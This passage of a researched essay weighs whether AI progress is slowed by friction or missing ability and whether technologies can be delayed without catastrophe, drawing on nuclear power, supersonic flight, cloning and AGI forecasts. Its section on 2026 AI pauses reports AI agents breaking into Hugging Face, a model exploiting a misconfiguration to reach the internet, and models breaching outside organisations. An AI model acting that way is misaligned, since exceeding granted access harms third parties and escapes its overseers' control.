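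Demirer and colleagues didn't assign the tools at random either, so someone may adopt a new tool just as a busy project begins. To check for this, they ran the same test on programming tools without AI. Their data also leave out software that companies build for internal use. For consumer software, they looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps since mid-2025, but no rise in the total use of new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet.

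A human bottleneck can come from missing ability or from friction. If people have to review code because AI can't do it reliably, the cause is missing ability, but if AI can do it and firms don't yet trust it, the cause is friction. The company that He and colleagues studied handed much of its reviewing to AI, and the share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise. Some of the human reviewing may therefore have been habit. But reversals are a crude measure of quality, because they miss security holes and code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

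### Claims from 2025 that no longer hold

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering was hard to measure but appeared modest. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied were labelled as AI-authored, and developers were producing far more pull requests. "Modest" no longer describes what AI can do. The figures for releases and app use better support Narayanan and Kapoor's wider argument that ability and economic effect are different things.

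In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly with AI. Patel still cited this result in a February 2026 interview as a reason to doubt reports of higher productivity. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it can't establish how current agents perform, although the weak result for older repositories suggests that mature code may still be difficult for them. Patel also asked in the interview where all the new software was. Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store had seen sharp increases in new apps, but those apps had few users.

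Patel's revenue figures also went out of date quickly. In December 2025 he wrote that revenue was too low by a factor of 10,000. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, Anthropic's reported revenue alone is now within a factor of 500 of that total.

Amodei forecast in 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He says this came true at Anthropic and some of its customers, but calls it a very weak test. He guessed in the same conversation that coding models were speeding up work by 15 to 20% overall.

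### Measuring friction separately from delay

Friction explains a delay only if there is evidence of it besides the delay. Someone who infers friction from slow adoption, and then uses it to explain the slow adoption, has an account that would fit any technology, including a useless one. Patel's argument risks being circular too, because he infers missing ability from low revenue and then uses it to explain the low revenue. He expects that when models clear the next hurdle and still don't bring in trillions of dollars, he will decide that the work required more ability than he had realised. He may be right, but if he reasons this way every time, no amount of slow adoption could persuade him that firms were causing the delay.

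Measuring each stage separately can help distinguish friction from missing ability. Narayanan proposes benchmarks for methods, trials with working professionals for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for later changes. If benchmark scores rise but professionals in trials get no more done, the problem is in the product. If the trials go well but few firms buy the product, friction is more likely.

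It also helps to find cases in which one cause stays the same while the other varies.

| Comparison | If friction is the main cause | If ability is missing |
|---|---|---|
| New and old firms in one industry | New firms need far fewer staff | New firms hire people for the same jobs |
| One AI product in small and large firms | Large firms start later, then gain as much | Both gain little |
| Random teams get a better model and no other help | Output barely changes | Output jumps |
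| Random teams get training, time or a bonus, with the same model | Output jumps | Output barely changes |
| An AI with full access and a new employee do one job for six months | The AI keeps up | The employee pulls ahead |

The bonus experiment with soccer-ball makers in Sialkot was the kind of test described in the fourth row. A software company could run one by giving some teams paid time to learn its AI tools. It could also run the test in the third row by releasing each new model to randomly chosen teams first, which would avoid the problem that He and colleagues could not overcome.

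New firms are easier to observe because no experiment is needed. A company founded in 2026 has no old software to replace, no staff to retrain and no established procedures to change. If AI could already do most office work, some of these companies should be taking customers from established rivals while employing far fewer people. Founders choose businesses that suit AI, though, so a few successes in programming would be weak evidence about insurance or law. A new insurer would also need a licence, capital and a reputation even if its AI were perfect.

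## Can people delay a technology on purpose, without a disaster?

Firms that struggle to use AI still want it to work, but governments, professions and companies have deliberately delayed other technologies in peacetime, sometimes for decades. It is often unclear how much of the delay they caused, because many of these technologies were also expensive or had few buyers.

### Ways to hold a technology back

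The most direct way to delay a technology is to ban it. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of strep A vaccines. The American drug regulator forbade human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Licensing permits a technology but makes each builder apply for approval, which takes time and money. Liability discourages manufacturers who expect to pay for accidents. Funders can also withdraw their money, as the US Congress did from Boeing's planned supersonic airliner in 1971.

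People who would lose from a technology sometimes organise against it. The cutters in Sialkot resisted the new die one workshop at a time, but American dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts went on strike together in October 2024, and their contract keeps fully automated equipment out of the ports until 2030.

Scientists can also refuse to do or support certain research. In 1974 molecular biologists agreed to stop some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed about seven months later, after agreeing on safety rules at the Asilomar conference in California. Opposition to geoengineering has lasted longer. One proposal is to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study from AI Impacts, the research group Grace co-founded, estimates that this would directly cost $1–10 billion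 a year and bring global benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Most climate scientists oppose research on it, which makes funding scarce. As a result, no government knows whether the risks are small, and the estimated benefit is uncertain.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint and abandonment. In his essay on the project, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he writes that governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. In England, investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

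Not every delay on Maas's list was deliberate. For example, nobody added the flying shuttle, a simple device, to the loom until 1733, after five thousand years of weaving. Maas describes the cases as candidates, many of which need further study. He also suspects there are other cases of restraint he can't find, because people keep few records of machines they decided not to build.

### Nuclear power

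In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have roughly a thousand reactors by 2000, but it had 104. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978. That collapse came before the accident people often blame for the shortfall, the partial meltdown of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979.

Weak demand was one cause. American electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, but after the oil crisis of 1973, growth fell to about 3%. Over ten years, demand would then rise by 34% instead of 97%, so a utility that had planned for the faster growth would have needed only about a third of the new capacity.

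Construction costs were also rising before 1979. Regulation contributed, since new safety rules sometimes forced builders to redo finished work, and every month of delay added interest on the loans. Utilities also raised costs by ordering larger reactors than anyone had experience running, and by seldom building the same design twice. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that most of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision. Safety rules explain some of those costs, so regulation and expense can't be fully separated. After Three Mile Island, the regulator stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and ordered further changes, which mainly hurt plants already under construction.

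Europe provides clearer evidence of restraint. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. About 30 people died within months, and United Nations agencies later estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of those most exposed. Technical work continued across much of the world, but the accident led Italians to vote against nuclear power in a referendum in November 1987, and by 1990 the country had shut its last reactors. Construction costs can't explain the shutdowns, because Italy had already built the reactors. Austria shows that restraint doesn't require an accident. In November 1978, before Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, Austrians voted narrowly against opening a finished plant.

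France knew about the same accidents and kept building until reactors supplied about three quarters of its electricity. Political choices therefore made a large difference, though a country that rejected nuclear power for other reasons might also have found it too expensive. AI Impacts estimates that some countries lose billions or tens of billions of dollars a year, and thousands or tens of thousands of lives, by resisting nuclear power.

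### Supersonic passenger flight

An aircraft that flies faster than sound creates shock waves, which people on the ground hear as a boom like thunder. In 1964 the US government flew military jets faster than sound over Oklahoma City for six months to find out whether people would get used to the booms. By the end, about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they couldn't live with them.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over the United States in 1973. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the FAA's proposal to repeal the ban, says that researchers could not identify a level of sonic boom that the public would accept, so the agency prohibited supersonic speeds. The agency added that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground.

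In the 1960s the FAA expected airlines to be flying about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Only 14 Concordes, built by Britain and France, entered airline service. Concorde burned about as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a Boeing 747, which could carry around four times as many passengers. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy it in January 1973, two months before the FAA issued its ban on civil supersonic flight over the United States and well before that year's jump in oil prices. The airlines may have expected the ban, since the FAA had proposed it in 1970.

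Supersonic flight remained legal over the oceans, yet only the state-owned British and French airlines bought Concordes. The Soviet Union let its supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, fly over land, but it carried passengers for only about seven months. So high costs would probably have kept supersonic travel rare even without the overland ban. But the ban closed routes such as New York to Los Angeles, and a larger market might have paid for a more efficient successor. Manufacturers also had no settled noise limits to design for. The FAA began considering noise standards for new supersonic aircraft in 1986, proposed some in 1990 and withdrew them in 1994.

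The ban may soon end. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal it by 3 December that year, according to The National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The agency missed that deadline and published its proposal on 2 July 2026. Under the proposal, an aircraft could break the sound barrier over land if its boom created a pressure of no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot at the surface, compared with about 2 for Concorde.

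Pilots can meet this limit with a technique called Mach cutoff, flying at a speed and altitude where the atmosphere bends the shock waves back upwards. The American company Boom Supersonic flew a test aircraft this way in February 2025, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). The technique works only at speeds slightly above the speed of sound, so it would save less time than flying at Concorde's speed. The FAA has also promised a second rule, on noise at take-off and landing, and both rules are due to be final by mid-2027, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026). If airlines still don't buy supersonic aircraft after that, it will be harder to blame the ban.

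### Human cloning

In February 1997 Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Four years later, the fertility doctors Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos said they expected to clone a human baby within about two years. In 2002 a company with ties to the Raëlian religious movement claimed that a cloned baby had been born, but it never produced proof. As of late 2026, nobody has shown that a cloned person exists.

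Grace cites human cloning and genetic modification as technologies that countries have barely pursued, without any explicit agreement between them, although she thinks they would make a country more competitive. Many countries ban reproductive cloning, but the United States has no federal law against it, and a 2005 United Nations declaration on cloning is not binding. A Chinese court enforced the norm against genetic modification when it imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui after he edited the genes of human embryos that became babies.

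Cloning is also unreliable and dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. In 2018, Chinese researchers announced the first monkeys cloned by the same basic method. They had transferred 79 embryos into 21 surrogates to get two healthy babies. A doctor who tried this with people would expect many miscarriages and perhaps dying newborns. The failure rate stays high partly because ethical rules forbid the experiments that might reduce it.

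The norm against human cloning has lasted almost thirty years, but people have had little temptation to break it. Most people who want children have other ways to have them, and any national advantage from cloning would take a generation to appear. The norm is therefore weaker evidence that people could delay a technology that would make its owner rich within a year.

### Flying cars

The engineer J. Storrs Hall argues in *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018) that flying cars were technically possible decades ago. He blames their absence on regulation, lawsuits, institutions that protect established ideas, and a growing hostility to using more energy.

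The small-aircraft industry is his best evidence. American manufacturers shipped nearly 18,000 aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and they blamed much of the decline on lawsuits. In 1994 Congress barred most claims over defects in small aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna, which had stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986, started again. But the industry shipped fewer than 3,000 aircraft in 2000. Either liability was only part of the problem, or the industry had lost suppliers and customers that it couldn't quickly recover.

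Critics reply that energy, noise and safety would have kept flying cars rare anyway. The minimum power needed to hover is

P = √(T³ / 2ρA)

where T is the upward thrust, ρ is the density of air and A is the area that the rotors sweep. A one-tonne machine with 10 square metres of rotor needs about 200 kilowatts even with perfect rotors, roughly ten times what a car uses at motorway speed. Four times the rotor area would halve the power, but the machine would no longer fit in a driveway. A flying car with wings avoids hovering, but its owner has to drive to a runway.

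Safety is also a problem. American private flying has about one fatal accident per 100,000 hours, or about eight per 100 million miles at 120 miles an hour. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles. Commuters would probably fly worse than today's trained pilots unless computers did the flying.

Noise is less clear evidence against Hall, because if thousands of loud aircraft flew over a city, residents would demand limits, and those limits would be a form of restraint. The strongest evidence against him is Moulton Taylor's Aerocar, a flying car that regulators certified in 1956. A manufacturer wanted 500 orders before starting production, and Taylor found only about half that number.

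### Was the technology worth having?

Lists of restrained technologies will be too long if they include things that people didn't want. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars, which he says had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. But batteries were also a serious obstacle. A kilogram of petrol contains about 12,000 watt-hours. An early engine might waste five sixths of this and still deliver 2,000, whereas a kilogram of lead battery stored perhaps 20. Few country roads had anywhere to recharge. The wish to go touring was cultural, but electric cars lacked the range for it.

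Even if Maas is right about the buyers, they only chose a different car, which is not restraint. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* uses a stricter test for its main list, which includes a technology only if someone had a strong incentive to pursue it but held back because of harms that would not soon affect them, such as risks to distant people.

Maas warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that any technology people abandoned must have been unworkable. A valuable technology can also go undeveloped for years without anyone restraining it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but Grace points out that nobody seriously tried to develop penicillin as a drug until 1939. The need was great, since bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the start of that period.

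### The AI pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says the pause in training models for release lasted two weeks, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

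In September another research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from its systems, fixed the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a separate review but had not verified OpenAI's fixes for them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October.

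Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These companies slowed down after incidents far smaller than a catastrophe, though partly to make repairs they needed anyway. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, which hardly affects a forecast for 2035. But if a company lost 25 days every quarter, it would work only 265 days a year, and a five-year project would take almost seven years.

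A long halt to AI development would be harder to sustain. Maas observes that the technologies people held back in the past often had a distant, uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way, or were controlled by a single institution. AI already has paying customers, and several strong companies are competing to develop it.

Grace uses a simple game to show that rivals may still hold back. Two developers each decide whether to build a powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit, and a developer who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. If there is no danger, each does better by building, whatever the other does. Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a probability p that both lose 10 units in a disaster instead. Building alone is then worth

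9(1 − p) − 11p = 9 − 20p

Holding off together is worth 0, so a developer who expects the other to hold off should do the same if p is above 45%. If the other builds, building too is worth −1 − 10p and holding off is worth −10, so building is better unless p is above 90%. When p is between 45% and 90%, each developer does best by copying the other.

Grace made up the payoffs, and real companies disagree about the danger. But in this model, an incident that raised both developers' estimate of p from 20% to 60% could make a joint halt stable if each trusted the other to stop.

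## Why do some hold that only a catastrophe could cause a long delay?

Companies and governments can hold back a technology, but some writers think only a catastrophe could hold back artificial intelligence for long. In his 2016 talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the writer Sam Harris asks what could stop people from improving their computers, given how valuable intelligence is. He suggests a nuclear war, a global pandemic or an asteroid impact, and concludes that something would have to destroy civilization as we know it.

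Harris was describing a halt lasting generations. He said the rate of progress doesn't matter, because any progress will eventually lead to machines smarter than people. Some AI researchers had said this was 50 or 100 years away, and he objected only to their treating that as a reason not to worry. His argument therefore allows such a machine to arrive in 2110 without a catastrophe. Anyone who claims that only a catastrophe could cause a long delay would also have to show that the technology would otherwise come soon.

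The fuller argument rests on four claims, each meant to rule out an ordinary cause of delay. There are many ways to develop the technology, so a technical problem with one won't stop it. Many rivals want it, so if one holds back, another will go ahead. The rewards are large enough that investors will pay for difficult research and firms will put up with the trouble of reorganising. Progress has continued through past shocks, so a recession or a small war won't interrupt it for long. If all four claims are true, little besides a catastrophe could cause a long delay.

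### Vinge's thirty years

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made much of this argument at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He called this the Singularity and expected it to end the human era. Vinge knew that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for decades. The statistician I. J. Good had written in the 1960s that such a machine would probably exist before 2000. Vinge did not want his forecast to stay thirty years away forever, so he added that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

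Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large computer network and its users might do so together. People might connect themselves so closely to computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. Vinge gave the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, but he also wrote that the first three depended largely on better computer hardware. Slow progress in hardware could therefore delay all three.

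Vinge argued that rivalry would keep progress going even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. He thought automation brought such large military and economic advantages that a law against it would only ensure that someone else got it first. This is too strong as a general claim about technology, since governments have abandoned most of the nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. But several countries did build the bomb, and his argument holds if even one developer goes ahead.

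Vinge also described how the Singularity might never happen, even without a disaster. At a 1992 workshop, most participants thought computers would match the raw power of the human brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, which would mean the computers of the day might have been ten billion times too weak. If so, Vinge wrote, hardware might stop improving much in the early 2000s because people couldn't automate the design work needed for further improvement. The result would probably look like a golden age, but progress would have ended.

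His thirty years ended in March 2023 without a superhuman intelligence of the kind he described, but his outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed.

### Trends that ran through wars

The claim about past shocks comes mostly from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects the Singularity in 2045. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he charted how much computing $1,000 would buy over the twentieth century, from mechanical calculators to microchips. The amount grew exponentially, and he emphasised that the growth continued through two world wars and the Great Depression. If those events couldn't stop it, it is natural to think that only a worse event could do so.

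Kurzweil's chart is poor evidence about delay, however, because its scale hides delays of several years. Each step up the vertical axis stands for a large multiple, so more than a trillionfold increase fits on one page. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a five-year halt leaves it lower by a factor of about 5.7 (2^2.5) than it would otherwise have been. That would be a small dip on this chart, even though a machine due in 1940 would have arrived in 1945.

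The trend also measures the price of computing, which is weak evidence of when anyone will work out how to make a computer intelligent. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains that Kurzweil sees exponential curves everywhere, from economic output to the resolution of brain scans. Some steep trends have flattened without a catastrophe. World population grew by about 2% a year in the 1960s, and growth has since fallen below 1%, mainly because people chose to have fewer children.

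Even if Kurzweil is right, his evidence makes most disasters weaker explanations for delay. If two world wars left computing on schedule, another war of that size would be a poor explanation for AI arriving decades late. A catastrophe would have to be much more destructive than anything on his chart to explain that delay.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a more recent argument from trends in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He wrote that if AI's exponential progress continues, it can't be more than a few years before AI is better than people at essentially everything. He called this "not certain", though the trend has a ten-year record. His argument allows for the trend to end without a catastrophe. Amodei gave an example of an ordinary limit when he told Patel that Anthropic's revenue couldn't keep growing tenfold every year, because the economy is only so large.

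### Bostrom's conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more general principle, the technological completion conjecture. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* defines it as the claim that people will eventually obtain every technological capability the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological development continues. Bostrom's own version covers only important basic capabilities, not every device that could be built.

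The conjecture seems to support the catastrophe view, but only for capabilities that people never obtain. If physics allows an important capability and people never obtain it, then development must have stopped, and a catastrophe is one of the few things that could stop it everywhere. The conjecture gives no dates, so it is equally consistent with a machine arriving in 2040, 2140 or 3040, and it can't show that any particular delay is strange. A forecaster who wants a date has to add an estimate of how fast development will go, and that estimate could be wrong for any of the ordinary reasons.

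Bostrom (2009) points out that in the early days of our species, tens of thousands of years would pass without much technological progress. People still invented things during that time, but slowly.

Another philosopher, David Chalmers, included a similar condition in his argument for superhuman AI in *The Singularity*. He argued that AI will come, and will lead to much greater intelligence, unless there are "defeaters", which include disasters but also a lack of interest and deliberate prevention. Prinz (2013) notes in a reply that Chalmers allows centuries for the first step. A delay of several decades is therefore within Chalmers's timeline, and even a permanent failure might have a cause other than disaster.

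### An argument about 2120

In 2013 Carl Shulman and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had both spent years thinking about advanced AI, discovered that they disagreed by decades about when it would arrive. They were commenting on ahartell's *Update on Kim Suozzi (cancer patient in want of cryonics)* (2013), a LessWrong forum post about a young woman who had arranged to be frozen after her death. Someone mentioned Kurzweil's date of 2045 as a reason to hope for her revival. Shulman replied that past AI predictions had been poor and that the speed of individual processors had stagnated. Another reader then asked Shulman for his own estimate.

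Shulman defined the arrival of AGI as the point when it is technically feasible to build AI that can do almost anything a person can do. Assuming no catastrophe stopped progress, he put his median near the end of the century, though he called this "not a very stable or solid" estimate. Yudkowsky, who expected such an AI to be extremely dangerous, found the forecast "enormously optimistic" and said he would breathe a huge sigh of relief if he believed it.

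Shulman doubted that AI researchers were halfway to their goal, even after about sixty years of work during which computers had improved rapidly. He expected hardware progress to slow dramatically during the century. Big innovations in games, speech, vision and navigation didn't seem to be coming much faster than before. He also thought that the people who expected AGI before 2050 came mainly from groups selected for their enthusiasm about it.

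Yudkowsky then imagined learning that AGI had arrived in 2120 without any great catastrophe beforehand. He listed eight things this would make him more inclined to believe, and Shulman answered six of them.

| What Yudkowsky would come to believe | Shulman's reply |
|---|---|
| Misused biotechnology had not been a danger, and no global collapse or nuclear war had occurred | None (his forecast already assumed no catastrophe) |
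| Moore's law had almost stopped within 10 to 20 years of 2013 | Chip features would reach the size of atoms by about then, so the trend could well fail |
| Academic AI research was stagnating | "Stagnation" mostly means slower growth, and it was unclear how far the field had come since 1992 |
| Machine learning for stock trading had stalled, stayed secret or never led to AGI | None |
| Hopes for nanotechnology had been far too high, and protein folding remained unsolved or the field had stagnated | The enthusiasts had been too optimistic so far |
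| The economy had slowed, patent disputes had killed innovation, and fewer clever people had gone into technology | Populations in rich countries were shrinking |
| Regulation had held biotechnology back permanently | Even fast progress would have most of its effect after 2075 |
| Anders Sandberg had been wrong about uploading, or copying a human brain into a computer | Sandberg's own simulation gave a wide range of dates centred on about 2075 |

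Most of these replies accept the item but treat it as ordinary. Chipmakers had kept to Moore's law by shrinking the parts of a chip, which can't be made smaller than an atom. Progress beyond that limit would need new materials, designs or cooling. Shulman wouldn't have been surprised if the trend continued for a while, but he thought this was a reasonable place for it to fail. Yudkowsky himself found it relatively easy to believe that academic AI would stagnate, and not too hard to believe that biotechnology would be permanently regulated.

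Biotechnology would be a slow way to raise intelligence even without regulation, because children take time to grow up. Shulman allowed 10 to 20 years to develop the genetic methods, another ten for people to use them widely, and twenty more for the children to reach their most productive years. On this estimate, the first large group of enhanced researchers would be ready between 2053 and 2063, and they would then need time to produce results.

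The list is long because Yudkowsky believed there were several routes to AGI. If any one of them would have been enough, all of them must have failed in a world without AGI in 2119. The seven items after the first would have less than a 1% chance of all coming true if they were independent and each had an even chance, but several could have the same cause. A weaker economy would slow chip factories, universities and biotechnology firms together. Slower chips would also delay uploading, which Shulman thought would need a great deal of computing power and much better models of the brain.

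Those seven items are technical shortfalls, restraint and economic weakness, not catastrophes, and Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that they could delay AGI for a century. Someone who agrees with him will naturally think of a catastrophe first if AGI is very late. The list shows how many of his existing beliefs depended on AGI coming early without a catastrophe, but it isn't separate evidence that AGI would.

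Yudkowsky later asked Shulman in person for an exact figure. Shulman averaged his last several predictions and got 2083.

### The two forecasts in 2026

Several items on Yudkowsky's list now look wrong about the years since 2013. AI research did not stagnate. Machine learning led to systems that can write software and answer questions in almost any subject, and in 2020 DeepMind largely solved how to predict a protein's folded shape. Amodei told Patel that AI models had gone from the level of a clever high-school student to the beginnings of doctoral and professional work, and further in programming. Shrinking chips did become harder, as Shulman expected, but companies still got more computing power by designing chips for AI and buying far more of them.

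This progress supports Yudkowsky's doubts about a median near 2100. Shulman also changed his emphasis. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* quotes a later interview in which he said that the computing power used for AI was growing four times as fast as for most of the field's history. He compared this to a quick search through the amounts of computing power AGI might need, with an unusually high chance of finding the right amount in any one year.

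Neither forecast is settled, however. A median of 2083 leaves a 50% chance that AGI comes earlier, so AGI in 2030 wouldn't prove that Shulman's estimate was unreasonable in 2013. Yudkowsky's thought experiment was about 2120, and a long stall could still follow thirteen years of rapid progress.

The essay that quotes Shulman expects such a delay. It accepts his argument only if every necessary input is growing quickly, and claims that fundamental ideas about intelligence are not. It puts the median around 2075, with a long tail of later dates for three reasons: civilization might collapse, AGI might be extremely hard to make, or people might agree not to make it, though the essay gives this last possibility only a "sliver" of probability. The essay dates from 2023, before the current generation of AI agents, so its 3–10% chance of AGI within about 10 to 15 years may be too low. But its objection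 to the argument from rivalry doesn't depend on that number. If many people are trying to build AGI, someone will probably succeed once the necessary ideas exist, but we can't infer from this how long the ideas will take, and being unable to think of a cause for delay doesn't show that they will come soon.

### Software that never catches up

Vinge returned to the subject in February 2007 in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, the notes for a public talk. He imagined a future without superhuman AI and proposed that people might never work out how to write the software. He called the result the Age of Failed Dreams.

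Vinge's scenario begins with large software projects that try to use ever more powerful computers and fail. There were already real examples, including expensive projects at the FBI and the American tax authority. Customers then stop paying for faster hardware because nobody can use it properly, so manufacturers take longer to improve it. Moore's law fails even though no physical limit is in sight. Research into new materials slows too, partly because it had relied on each new generation of computers. By 2040, elderly computer enthusiasts in retirement homes are asking where the Singularity is.

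In this sequence, a technical shortfall reduces demand, which then slows the hardware that might have helped. Vinge, one of the best-known advocates of an early date, was therefore describing a long delay with no catastrophe before it. He was not withdrawing his forecast, since he still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome if there was no catastrophe.

One of his later scenarios does include a disaster, but it follows the delay. Without advanced AI to relieve environmental problems, countries return to nuclear confrontation and eventually fight a nuclear war. Someone looking back might wrongly conclude that the war was the reason advanced AI had not arrived by 2040.

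So far, demand for hardware has risen instead, because researchers found that a fairly general learning method, given enough data and computing power, could produce abilities that nobody had programmed. Vinge's scenario could still happen in a different form if customers decide that the next generation of AI isn't worth what it costs to train.

### Surveys that assume no disruption

Surveys of AI researchers often ask for forecasts that assume no catastrophe. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked several groups of experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Katja Grace and colleagues kept this instruction in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers,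 but asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is a stricter definition. The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

The instruction separates the pace of AI progress, which AI researchers may know something about, from nuclear war and pandemics, on which they have no special insight. Without it, a late date could come from someone who thinks AI is difficult or from someone who expects a war, and nobody could tell which.

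The condition implies that a major disruption could delay AI, which hardly anyone disputes, but not that only a disruption could. The answers suggest that AI could be delayed without one. Respondents were describing a world in which science continues undisturbed, and their combined 2023 forecast still gave an even chance that machines would not meet the definition by 2047.

Readers who want an unconditional forecast have to add back the risk of disruption. If there is a 10% chance of a disruption before 2047 that would prevent AI from arriving by then, the survey's 50% becomes 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%.

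The wording also leaves some cases unclear. One respondent might count a ban on training large models as a "major negative disruption", while another might see it as normal politics. If governments imposed such a ban in 2030 and AI arrived in 2070, the second respondent's forecast could be wrong, but the first respondent's would not apply because it assumed no such disruption.

### What Amodei thinks could prevent powerful AI

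In his February 2026 interview, Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90% and divided the remaining 10% into two roughly equal parts.

He assigned about 5% to shocks that would delay AI by ten years. His examples were internal turmoil at several companies at once, an invasion of Taiwan, and missiles destroying the factories that make advanced chips. Turmoil at companies is an ordinary cause of delay. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so an invasion could start a catastrophe, but it could also delay AI for years while other technical work continued across much of the world.

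Amodei assigned the other 5% to a technical shortfall. Developers can train a model on programming tasks because a computer can check whether the code works. Planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a fundamental scientific discovery is much harder to check. This was Amodei's main doubt about the technology itself, though he was almost certain that AI could learn these things too. He said that models were already applying skills from tasks with clear answers to tasks without them.

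So even a forecaster as confident as Amodei assigns about half of the remaining risk to the possibility that AI won't be good enough. He also allows for a shorter delay, and names no catastrophe to explain it. Fortune (2026) quotes him as believing the technology could exist in one to two years, and elsewhere in the interview he gave roughly even odds that it would arrive within one to three. Together with his 90% for ten years, this implies about a 40% chance that it arrives between three and ten years from now.

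His list leaves out deliberate restraint. The short training pauses later in 2026 couldn't cause a ten-year delay, but a much longer halt could, even without a war over Taiwan.

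## What have wars, plagues and collapses done to technology?

Catastrophes have delayed some technologies and sped up others, although the view that only a catastrophe could delay a technology for long assumes that they cause long delays. The Second World War held television back for years, but it also sped up the development of radar, penicillin and the atomic bomb. Delays of centuries have followed only when a whole society broke down or lost contact with others, and even then people elsewhere continued to develop technology.

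### Television

Britain had a regular television service before the Second World War. The National Science and Media Museum estimates that the country had about 20,000 sets on 1 September 1939, the day the BBC shut the service down. The service resumed on 7 June 1946, six years and nine months later. Ownership took a little longer to recover. Britain had about 15,000 television licences in 1947 and about 344,000 by 1950.

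American television stations stayed on the air with reduced schedules. In April 1942 the minimum they had to broadcast each week fell from fifteen hours to four, and NBC cancelled its commercial schedule, according to the MZTV Museum of Television's *Wartime Hours*. The trade magazine Broadcasting (1942) reported that stations were losing technicians to the armed forces and that factories had almost stopped making receivers.

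The Second World War interrupted the spread of television in Britain, although the technology already worked. Someone who predicted in 1938 when most British homes would have a set would have been about seven years too early because of the war, on top of any other mistake. Some research continued during the war, and the inventor John Logie Baird demonstrated colour television with a three-dimensional picture in December 1941.

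### Radar, penicillin and the atomic bomb

Many of the BBC's television engineers spent the war working on radar, which used similar technology, according to Google Arts & Culture. The US government set up the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which spent more than $536 million on research contracts. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat (2022) put this at ten to a hundred times what the government had been investing in research.

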